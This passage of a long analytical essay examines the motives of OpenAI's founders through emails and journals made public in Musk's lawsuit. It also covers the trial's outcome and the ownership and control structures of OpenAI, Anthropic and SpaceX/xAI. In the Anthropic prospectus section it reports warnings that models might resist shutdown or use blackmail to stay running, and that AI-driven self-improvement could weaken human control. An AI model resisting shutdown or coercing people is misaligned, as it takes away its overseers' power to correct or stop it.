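A leader's sincerity doesn't show whether the goal is sensible. Altman seems to have meant what he said in 2019 about asking an AGI for a business plan, but that didn't help his investors estimate whether OpenAI could build AGI or how much of the proceeds they would keep. A sincere leader may even be more dangerous. Someone who believes that AGI will save humanity, and that nobody else can be trusted to build it, has a reason to continue at a loss, whereas someone who only wants money will stop once AGI looks like a bad investment.

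## What the founders of OpenAI wrote in private

Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in August 2024, accusing them of turning a charity into a business. The lawsuit made public emails and text messages from OpenAI's first years, along with Brockman's private journal. The writers didn't expect strangers to read these papers, but only the journal was written without a reader to persuade. The emails contain some salesmanship, since many went to Musk, who was paying for most of OpenAI at the time.

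### Someone other than Google

On 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from the court record. Altman suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". A non-profit would hold the technology on the world's behalf, and the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". Musk replied that evening that it was probably worth a conversation.

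A month later, on 24 June, Altman wrote that the mission "would be to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment" and that safety should be "a first-class requirement", according to PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*. These two emails are the closest documented match to the race to build a "machine god" that critics describe. Altman wanted to be first, but he presented the aim as spreading the power of AI widely.

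In the May email, Altman doesn't say why Google would do a worse job, though anyone who justifies racing by pointing to a worse rival has to show that the rival is worse. He may have felt no need to explain, since Musk had publicly called AI an existential threat the year before. Altman had published a similar warning on his own blog three months before the email, so he didn't invent the fear to appeal to a rich man who already held it, as a cynic might suspect. He also mentioned pay in his first message, which makes it hard to argue that money entered the project only later.

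Musk wasn't attached to a pure charity either. In November 2015, Altman sent him a plan for a nonprofit whose board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied that the structure didn't seem optimal, and that an ordinary company with "a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better. OpenAI (2024) published this exchange and many later ones in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a post written to embarrass him.

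In February 2016, Musk told his colleagues that the chance of DeepMind succeeding would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He wanted a "high sense of urgency", because he had found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". In the race to AGI, overestimating competitors gives a company a reason to hurry even when they are far behind.

### Less than $10 billion

By the summer of 2017, the founders had concluded that donations would not pay for AGI. Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman on 12 July that Google Brain, one of Google's AI teams, had around 100,000 graphics chips, while OpenAI had 600 and needed 5,000 as soon as possible. He believed that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". In as little as four years, he wrote, an overnight experiment would use enough computing power for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", with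 the right algorithm. He expected that finding the algorithm would take another two to four years, which put AGI between 2023 and 2025 at the earliest.

Sutskever was asking for money, so the email is partly a pitch. But he also told Musk that robotics should be "completely solved" within three years, and that by the end of August, seven weeks away, his team would completely solve the problem of images altered to fool an AI. Neither happened on schedule. Someone deceiving a funder would have avoided promises the funder could check so soon, so the email is better evidence of overconfidence than of deceit.

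The cost soon changed the founders' minds about the non-profit. According to a text Brockman sent on 13 July, Musk thought a non-profit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI and warned that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman agreed completely, and proposed that OpenAI add a for-profit business in 2018 and become a government project at an unspecified later date.

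### "An AGI dictatorship"

The founders then had to decide who would control the business. On 4 September, Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, texted Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60% of it. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI also says Musk insisted on being chief executive, wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars, and surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. These three claims are his opponents' recollections.

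Musk's own email of 13 September is firmer evidence. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". OpenAI's summary of the email leaves out the second half of that sentence. Musk imagined a board that would grow to perhaps 16 people, and he thought it might end up "deciding the fate of the world". He would appoint four of its members, and he called the resulting 25% influence his minimum comfort level. Two days later, his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for this plan. The founders called it a "b-corp", a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

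On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman backed out in an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want such control, they wrote, but had shown in the negotiation that it was extremely important to him. They described OpenAI's purpose as "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis might create one, so they thought it foolish to set up a company in which Musk could become the dictator.

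They were almost as blunt with Altman. They wrote that they didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, since his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and wanted to know how it connected to his political goals. They also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They said they had kept quiet about control because they thought their shares were good enough.

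Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and that discussions were over. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" paying for their start-up. Altman wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

This email is the best evidence in the case that the fear of concentrated power was real, because Sutskever and Brockman risked a great deal by sending it. They expected that they might lose both Musk and Altman, and they did lose most of Musk's support. They also stood to gain, since they would have more power in a company that Musk didn't control. Their questions to Altman show that two people who had founded a company with him could not tell what he wanted, which is a reason for caution in judging his motives from interviews.

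### Brockman's journal

Brockman's journal records his wish to be rich and his unease about how he might become rich. In 2017 he wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and wondered whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's notes seemingly point to plan with Altman to oust Musk*. He also asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Musk's lawyer later questioned him about that line in court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). In another passage, quoted by The Republic, he considered switching to a for-profit and wrote that "making the money for us sounds great and all".

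The two sides fought hardest over Brockman's notes of 6 November 2017. Musk's lawyers quoted the sentence "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp" as proof of a secret plan. OpenAI published more of the entry, in which Sutskever says just beforehand that his preferences are "not set in stone" and that he could be happy in a non-profit. Brockman also recorded that Altman would have liked Musk to stay involved, but said "let's figure out the b-corp" if Brockman and Sutskever weren't going to be happy in the non-profit. Altman had declared his enthusiasm for the non-profit less than seven weeks earlier, but was now ready to give it up to keep his two colleagues motivated.

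Further on, Brockman wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". The lie would have been a promise that he did not want to make, although The Next Web reported that he had called the non-profit mission a lie. OpenAI says that Musk had demanded such a promise, along with two more board seats and an agreement not to poach staff, and that Brockman and Sutskever never gave it. The next lines support this, because in them Brockman drafted an honest alternative, saying that they had concerns and wanted to see how much money they could raise.

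Other lines in the same entry are harder to read innocently. Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He expected a nasty fight if they created a for-profit, after which Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". He also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him, and called that "pretty morally bankrupt". Brockman was looking for words that would be literally true while keeping open an option that he knew Musk would resent. He seems to have cared about both money and the charity, since either motive alone would have given him less reason to worry about the wording.

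He kept to that approach. On 31 January 2018, twelve weeks later, he emailed Musk that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit" because its "fiduciary duty should be to humanity". He wrote this under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool". The email doesn't quite commit OpenAI to remaining a non-profit, though a donor could easily have read it that way. OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019.

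In his journal, Brockman also compared Musk's stated beliefs with his actions. Zilis had told Brockman that Musk wouldn't put his personal fortune into OpenAI or give up on Mars. If Musk really thought AGI would come first and "change everything", Brockman wrote, "then why not?" The question was fair, since Musk said that AI could end the human race. But Musk had complained to Brockman that he was providing 70% of the cash, more than anybody else who claimed to be worried.

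### Musk leaves

Musk had suggested that OpenAI become part of Tesla, his car company. In his November notes, Brockman ranked a b-corp first and the non-profit ahead of Tesla. On the day of the "moral high ground" email, Musk had told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". In its timeline, OpenAI adds the words "unless we merged into Tesla", but in the email it published, Musk proposed a major expansion of OpenAI, of Tesla's AI work, or of both.

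Elon Musk left OpenAI in February 2018. That December he wrote that without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant to the contest with Google was "0%. Not 1%", and told the others to raise billions of dollars a year immediately "or forget it". When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm, he asked OpenAI to make clear that he had no financial interest in the new arm. According to OpenAI, he also turned down shares more than once.

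Musk's refusal of shares in OpenAI, which investors later valued at $852 billion, is limited evidence that he wasn't motivated by money, because someone who sees no chance of success has little reason to want shares. His behaviour fits a desire for control at least as well. He offered to build a for-profit OpenAI that he would run, but lost interest when he would not be in charge.

### What the court decided

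OpenAI asked the court in October 2025 to dismiss Musk's claims without a trial, arguing that he had no right to sue over the donations, that nobody had made him a false promise, and that he had waited too long. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in January 2026. She wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026). She treated this as a reason to hold a trial and did not find that Brockman had deceived anyone.

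The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks in April and May 2026. Musk claimed that OpenAI had misused gifts made for a public purpose (breach of charitable trust) and that Altman and Brockman had profited at the charity's expense (unjust enrichment). He accused Microsoft of helping. He wanted the court to remove Altman, undo the for-profit structure and send $150 billion to a charitable trust, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

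Musk told the jury that the case was simple, because "it's not OK to steal a charity". AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied promising to remain a non-profit forever, and said that Musk knew this and sued because he couldn't have control. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers also argued that Musk gave his money without conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. Altman had already named that rival in 2015.

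Altman testified that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also testified. Former OpenAI directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley described the doubts the board had about Altman's truthfulness before it fired him in 2023.

Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. When Musk's lawyer asked why he hadn't given most of it to the non-profit, Brockman replied that his financial interests still came second to the mission, according to Askhoma's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. He had been more candid in his deposition, the sworn questioning before the trial. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026) reports that he agreed there that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motive, but said that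 "it definitely mattered". He also admitted that he had never given OpenAI the $100,000 he had mentioned in an email asking others to donate.

Musk's motives for suing were just as open to question. Musk (2026) stated in a pretrial filing that he was suing to stop private interests from taking over a public charity, and the damages he sought would have gone to charity. But a court order breaking up OpenAI would also have helped his own AI company, xAI. Two days before the trial, he texted Brockman about settling. When Brockman suggested dropping the claims against individuals, Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". The judge kept this exchange from the jury because settlement talks are not admissible.

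On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They had to decide whether any harm to him came before August 2021 for the first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third. Musk described three phases of growing suspicion, the last beginning around 2022. The Ringer (2026) observes that his old tweets and emails suggested he had felt betrayed years before the cut-off dates. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

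The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that he would struggle, since the timing was a question of fact and she saw substantial evidence for the jury's answer. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that xAI is appealing in a separate case about trade secrets, but for the charity case it reports only Musk's promise to appeal.

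### The papers and the five motives

The founders expressed fear of a rival earlier and more often than any other motive. The rival they feared changed from Google to China and then to Musk, who had helped found OpenAI to stop somebody else from controlling AGI. Fear of rivals should also make people willing to slow down together, but the founders' messages show little sign of that. In his second sentence to Musk, Altman dismissed the idea of stopping AI, and he didn't suggest talking to Google.

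The founders also seem to have believed in the mission, at least in that they expected AGI and thought it mattered enormously who built it. Sutskever's forecasts and the September email are hard to explain otherwise. They believed much less in the non-profit, which all four were willing to give up within two years of the launch, once it made it hard to raise money. This is evidence against treating the non-profit and the mission as the same thing, as Musk did in court, but it doesn't show that the founders had stopped caring about AGI.

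By his own account, Brockman wanted to be rich. But if money had been all he wanted, accepting Musk's terms in September 2017 would have been an easier way to get it, with the world's most famous entrepreneur as backer. Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they would give up their equity if that was what it took to work with him. That offer was easy to make in an email, and Brockman ended up with a stake worth $30 billion.

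The founders' private writing gives some support to the theory that AGI is mainly a fundraising story, but less than it gives to the other theories. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince "reputable people" that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that those people had a "very large appetite" for investing. He plainly knew the prediction was useful for raising money, but he also believed it enough to plan his own life around it.

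The founders' struggle for control is the hardest evidence to interpret. Someone who loves power will fight to run the company, but so will someone who thinks AGI will decide the world's future and trusts nobody else with it. The more seriously the founders took AGI, the riskier it was for them to trust one another. A fight over control is therefore poor evidence that a founder doesn't believe in the mission.

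### Whose papers they are

Musk and OpenAI chose most of these documents, and both trimmed them to suit their arguments. Some of the emails still have long passages blacked out. Brockman's journal is also easy to misread, because he wrote down what other people told him without always marking which words were theirs. For instance, the boast about being able to raise a billion dollars for Tesla in a week is Musk's.

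Brockman also looks greedier than the others partly because he kept a journal. Musk and Altman appear mostly in messages written for other people, and nobody knows what either would have written about money in a private journal. People write down passing thoughts that they later reject, and one line about a billion dollars can't show how much that thought mattered to Brockman compared with his other thoughts.

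The papers come from one company, mostly between 2015 and 2018. No lawsuit has made public the early correspondence of Anthropic or Meta's AI teams in the same way, so we can only guess whether their leaders had the same mixture of motives. Even for OpenAI, the letters show the motives of people who had no product to sell and were unsure that they could raise $150 million for the following year.

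## What contracts, share structures and a prospectus commit the companies to

Letters and diaries record what the founders wanted, but a company can drop a private wish without consequence. Commitments in contracts, share structures and securities filings are harder to drop, because someone may be able to sue over them. However, some of the AI companies' best-known promises give nobody the right to sue.

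### OpenAI's charter and its profit cap

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that the company will stop competing with a safer project that nears AGI first, and will help it instead. The charter is a public statement that no rival signed, so no rival could sue OpenAI for continuing to compete. It also leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements" that OpenAI would negotiate when the time came.

The charter gained some legal weight after March 2019, when OpenAI announced a for-profit company under the non-profit's control. The company's operating agreement put the mission and the charter's principles ahead of any duty to make a profit. It advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. If OpenAI's directors had stopped competing with a rival and started helping it, those investors would have had little ground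 to complain. But neither the investors nor the rival could have forced the directors to do so.

OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence what AGI does to society. So it planned to keep competing unless a trustworthy rival was close to building AGI first. The charter's example of that condition was a better-than-even chance of success within two years, which no longer looks remote. In February 2026, Amodei's hunch was that a "country of geniuses" was as likely as not within one to three years, yet OpenAI has not publicly offered to stand aside for Anthropic. The two companies did discuss a merger in November 2023, and Sutskever later testified that the proposal would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. But those talks arose because OpenAI's directors had fired Altman, and they ended without a deal.

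The 2019 structure also limited what investors could earn. OpenAI's first backers could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would get anything above that. For example, a backer who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

That is a generous limit. If a backer had a one-in-20 chance of reaching the cap, the investment would still be worth five times its cost on average, so the cap gave investors little reason to stay away. It mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history. Unlike a believer, someone who privately thought AGI was impossible would have expected to lose nothing by promising away the profits above the cap, so it is poor evidence of what the founders believed in 2019. A better test was whether they would keep the cap once OpenAI was worth enough for it to matter.

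### The 2025 recapitalisation

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. It had said in December 2024 that investors wanted conventional equity before putting in money on the scale it needed. The for-profit company became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26% of it, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

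Suppose, for illustration, that the investors' capped claims had totaled $500 billion. If OpenAI then made $600 billion for its owners, the non-profit would have received $100 billion under the old rules and would get $156 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI made $10 trillion, the non-profit would have received $9.5 trillion under the old rules but would get $2.6 trillion under the new ones, plus whatever the warrant adds. The new rules leave the non-profit better off if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but much worse off if AGI pays as well as the founders hoped, which is the one case for which OpenAI designed the cap.

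OpenAI had also planned to end the non-profit's control. It reversed that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, and the Foundation still appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them. Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general announced, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security. A committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model. These are probably OpenAI's firmest commitments because public officials monitor them, but officials had to ask for them. They concern whether a model is safe to release and don't oblige OpenAI to let a rival go first.

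In practice, public benefit corporation status lets directors sacrifice profit for safety but rarely forces them to. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the company's stated public benefit, but doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, so other people harmed by the company's AI can't use this rule. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Even then, a court will accept a decision by informed directors with no conflict of interest unless no sensible person would have approved it.

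### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

For several years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which Microsoft could enforce in court, licensed only the technology OpenAI developed before reaching AGI. OpenAI's board had the right to decide when that had happened, so the company could have cut off its largest investor's access to later technology by declaring that it had reached AGI.

In December 2024 *The Information* reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a financial test for AGI the year before. OpenAI would reach AGI once it had systems capable of generating the maximum profit that its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. This is an odd way to define intelligence, but it makes sense for an investor, who would lose access to the technology only once it could generate enough profit to repay the investment. The test also made it harder for OpenAI, which was losing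 money, to declare AGI just to escape the contract.

OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the AGI clause in their contract as part of OpenAI's 2025 recapitalisation. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, and OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue until the panel verified AGI. The companies amended the contract again in April 2026, so that OpenAI's payments now run to 2030 whatever its technology achieves, up to a total limit, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive.

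The original clause is weak evidence that lawyers took AGI seriously, because Microsoft may have thought AGI would never happen and that it was conceding little. Microsoft's later bargaining is better evidence. By 2025 it wanted to keep its rights even after AGI was reached, which would make sense if it thought AGI might arrive before 2032. It could also have wanted to avoid a lawsuit over a term with no agreed definition.

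Another term is better evidence of a wish to be first. Until October 2025 the contract barred Microsoft, OpenAI's richest partner, from pursuing AGI by itself, so OpenAI had used its bargaining power to limit competition. Exclusive deals are common in business and can have ordinary commercial motives, but OpenAI could have welcomed a second well-funded developer if it had cared only that somebody responsible built AGI. It eventually gave up this protection in a deal that also let it do more, such as develop some products with other companies.

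### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since it began in 2021. Willison (2026) found the founding certificate, in which the company promised to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The current wording is "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested the legal duty to balance this purpose against profit could lead some investors to pay less for the shares, which would cost the founders money.

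In 2023 Anthropic's founders added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described them that year as ceding control of the board to experts who would gain little from the company's success. The Trust holds one special share, Class T, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. It is meant to have five independent trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety and national security, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

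The founders took back much of the power when they prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026. A new company, Founder LLC, holds a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, however many other shares Anthropic issues. Seven co-founders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, are its members and have one vote each. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can therefore decide how to cast the share's votes. Ben Mann isn't a member, though Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that people often call him a co-founder.

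The public buys Class A shares, which together carry the other 49.9% of the votes. Anthropic warns these buyers that they can't change the outcome of a vote or an election of directors "regardless of how they vote". The seven founders also own Class A shares. After the offering, each will hold about 3.2% of that class and 1.6% of the company's votes, according to figures in another Financial Express article. Adding those votes to the 50.1% gives the founders about 61% of the total, though they will own less than a quarter of the Class A stock.

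They can't simply ignore the Trust, however, because it chooses most of the board.

| Decision | Who decides | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits in most of the board's seats | The Trust, with the Class T share | The founders and employees together |
| Ordinary shareholder votes, including on the other directors | Any four of the seven founders, with the Class F share | No other shareholders, while the Class F share lasts |
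| Who runs the company | The board | The Trust, by replacing directors |

According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who analyzed the prospectus in his newsletter thezvi, employees receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. Class E shares have no financial value but carry votes on special matters, and with the support of those votes, the founders can overrule the Trust. Anthropic had already said when it introduced the Trust in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent.

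If the trustees decided that the founders had become reckless, they could replace directors until the board was willing to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. The founders couldn't prevent this with the Class F share alone, so the outcome would depend on whom the employees supported. Employees also had this influence at OpenAI in 2023, when staff threatened to leave unless Altman came back, but Anthropic's employees would have votes and wouldn't need to threaten to resign.

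The Class F share lapses about three years after fewer than three founders remain at Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. Five of the seven founders would have to leave before that period began. Once the share lapsed, the Trust would be the main power at the company.

### Protection or entrenchment?

Anthropic says its founders need protection from the stock market. It calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns that they may make decisions that conflict with the company's short-term or long-term financial interests (The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, relaying Reuters). Limited liability gives shareholders less reason for caution than the public has, and a board that shareholders could vote out might release a dangerous model to improve a bad quarter's results. UA.News'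 *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* notes that the structure also makes a hostile takeover harder.

There is also a practical reason. Weinberg and Pau, reporters at *The Information*, wrote that extra votes had become common for technology founders, but that Anthropic's co-founders had never had them. They own relatively little of their company, so an ordinary public offering would have left them at risk of being outvoted.

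A less flattering reading is that the share protects the founders whether or not they protect the mission. Four founders who had lost interest in safety would still have the same 50.1%. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through special shares with no trust or public-benefit purpose to justify them, which suggests that founders like control for its own sake. If greedy shareholders were the only threat, Anthropic could also have given the 50.1% to the Trust, which already existed to guard the mission. Mowshowitz doubts that the Trust would be much of a safeguard anyway, because he thinks it serves good corporate governance more than AI safety.

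The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, a Reuters analysis of a draft prospectus, points to the irony of Anthropic warning in the same document that AI could concentrate power in ways that harm society. A defender could answer that seven people are safer than one, and that someone has to be in charge.

The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, and each is selling only about 1.4% of his or her shares in the offering. People who mainly wanted to be rich would do neither, unless they doubted that anyone would hold them to the pledge. But the founders are keeping votes even on shares whose value goes to others. Dario Amodei, for instance, has irrevocable permission to vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are accounts for charitable giving.

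A founder who gives away wealth but keeps control might believe in the mission and trust nobody else with it, or might love power and already have enough money. Amodei expects the decisive years to come soon, and Mowshowitz observes that the founders' control should outlast them, so the Trust would take over after the most important decisions. That timing is consistent with either motive. A believer willing to have his own judgment checked could have accepted a Class F share that expired on a fixed date, or one that the trustees could cancel on their own.

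### What Anthropic will not promise

Anthropic calls its aim its "Company Purpose" in the prospectus it published in October 2026, and the Los Angeles Times columnist counted the phrase 42 times. The commitment is weaker than the repetition makes it seem, because Anthropic adds, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose".

Risk warnings fill 93 of the 335 pages of Anthropic's IPO filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist being shut down or use blackmail to stay running. It also warns that people could use its models for cyberattacks or to design biological weapons, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports. When Reuters described similar warnings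 in September, Byron Deeter, an Anthropic investor, said people were "just reacting to a draft", but the warning about existential risk was still there in October.

These pages are weak evidence that anyone at Anthropic is afraid. American law requires a company selling shares to describe the main risks, and buyers can sue over a material falsehood or omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A clear warning makes such a lawsuit harder to win. Lawyers include every risk they can think of because adding a warning costs almost nothing, while omitting one could cost billions. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks. Anthropic's lawyers had another reason to mention extinction. The chief executive had discussed the danger in public for years, so leaving it out of the prospectus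 would have looked like hiding it.

Readers disagree about whether the prospectus sounds alarming. The Los Angeles Times columnist thought Anthropic was making a remarkable effort to warn investors that the future of humanity is at stake. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger more seriously, thought the company was playing it down to sound normal. He complains that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice. In one sentence that supports his complaint, Anthropic writes that the risk arises if advanced systems are "not developed and deployed responsibly". It doesn't name who might fail to do so, although it is one of the few companies that could.

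The prospectus is much better evidence of what Anthropic is unwilling to guarantee. A chief executive who tells an audience that his company will make AI safe faces no penalty if he is wrong. But buyers can sue over a prospectus, and in this one the company says that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful". It won't promise to put shareholders' returns first or to achieve its purpose.

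Anthropic also does not promise that it could pay for the damage from a catastrophe caused by AI. It warns that any single insurer, and perhaps even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity to cover the losses. Anthropic has therefore told investors in writing that a disaster could leave it owing more than it could pay.

Anthropic's prospectus counts against the theory that companies talk about AGI only to raise money. If the theory were right, they should make more modest claims where a false statement is a legal risk. But Anthropic told investors that AI would transform every part of the economy more than industrialisation or electricity did, in a passage quoted in The Nation's *The Gospel According to Anthropic*. It also described "Powerful AI" that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains", which is close to the definition in Amodei's 2024 essay.

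Putting "we believe" before the claim about the economy reduces the legal risk without removing it. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015, in a case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, that a sincere opinion in such a filing isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. A stated opinion can be false if the company doesn't hold it, or misleading if the company leaves out facts that undercut it. So Anthropic's leaders took a small legal risk if they don't believe what they wrote about AI, and almost none if they believe it but are mistaken.

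### AI that builds the next AI

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", by which he means recursive self-improvement. He also thinks Anthropic is telling investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

Other accounts of the filings support part of his reading. According to CBS News, Anthropic says it relies on its own technology to produce future models, and warns that a flaw in one model could pass to its successors and be "difficult to detect or remediate". It also warns that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to test and safeguard them. So Anthropic already uses AI to help build AI, and expects to depend on it more.

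In its amended prospectus of November 2026, Anthropic says it doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude safely design and build the next frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Earlier that year, in *When AI builds itself*, the company had warned that full recursive self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control of AI. "Core business plan" is therefore a fair description of research that AI speeds up from one generation to the next, but an overstatement if it means a loop with no people in it.

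The warning about rivals also needs some discounting. Almost every technology company tells investors that it will suffer if it falls behind, and a lawyer would insist on the sentence whether or not the managers were worried. Anthropic's warning is unusual because, if Mowshowitz is right, staying competitive may require something that the company doesn't yet know how to do safely in its complete form. The two-company race described earlier puts a careful developer in the same position when its rival hurries. Anthropic is considering a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety rules, to keep people in control of frontier development. But that policy is voluntary, and Anthropic can rewrite it.

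Anthropic said in November that it might soon cross its own threshold for sharply accelerated progress driven by AI. None of its current models had crossed it, and the company was still evaluating the data. It added that it hadn't always noticed such acceleration at once and might miss it again.

This is better evidence than the general warnings, because it concerns a particular threshold that Anthropic measures internally. The law also discourages companies from describing a known problem to investors as a mere possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a claim against Google's parent, Alphabet, which had warned of security failures in general terms. The shareholders alleged that its managers knew of a real one at the time. If Anthropic's staff could see the threshold approaching, its lawyers had good reason to tell investors.

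The warning could also help to sell the shares, because an investor who hopes to own part of the first company to automate AI research would be glad to read that this is close. Most risk factors describe events that would hurt shareholders, such as a lawsuit or a data leak, so a company gains nothing by exaggerating them. This one describes both a danger to the public and a possible fortune for the owners, so Anthropic had an incentive to sound confident about it as well as a duty to disclose it. The company's admission that it might fail to notice the acceleration is more persuasive, because no investor would pay more for the shares on that account.

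### SpaceX and xAI

Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI early in 2026 and filed its own prospectus in May. SpaceX's *S-1* (2026) explains the purchase by arguing that reusable rockets and the company's skill at making satellites could let it put enormous amounts of AI computing power into orbit cheaply and quickly. This argument about costs would make sense for a company that wanted to rent out computing power and had no interest in AGI.

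Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) concluded that SpaceX's offering depended more on hopes of future growth and deference to Musk than on the existing business. The unit that contains xAI and the social network X brought in only $818 million in the first quarter of 2026.

SpaceX also listed many legal and regulatory risks around xAI's chatbot, Grok (Swift, 2026, *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*). This list is no better a guide to Musk's fears than Anthropic's list is to Amodei's. Musk was warning publicly about AI years before the filing, and the lawyers' list would have been long even if he hadn't.

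Control is more concentrated at SpaceX than at Anthropic. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the prospectus, Musk alone can elect a majority of the directors as long as he holds most of the votes in a special class of shares, and the rest as long as he holds most of the votes overall. At Anthropic, four founders have to agree before the Class F share can be voted, and a separate body chooses most of the board.

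Elon Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a status like OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The company had dropped that status by May 2024, according to state records that CNBC obtained. Three months later, Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. In 2017 he had told his colleagues at OpenAI that his initial control of their proposed company would "change quickly", but Sutskever and Brockman refused to rely on that assurance. The SpaceX prospectus sets no date for his control of SpaceX to end.

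## What the companies spend and sell

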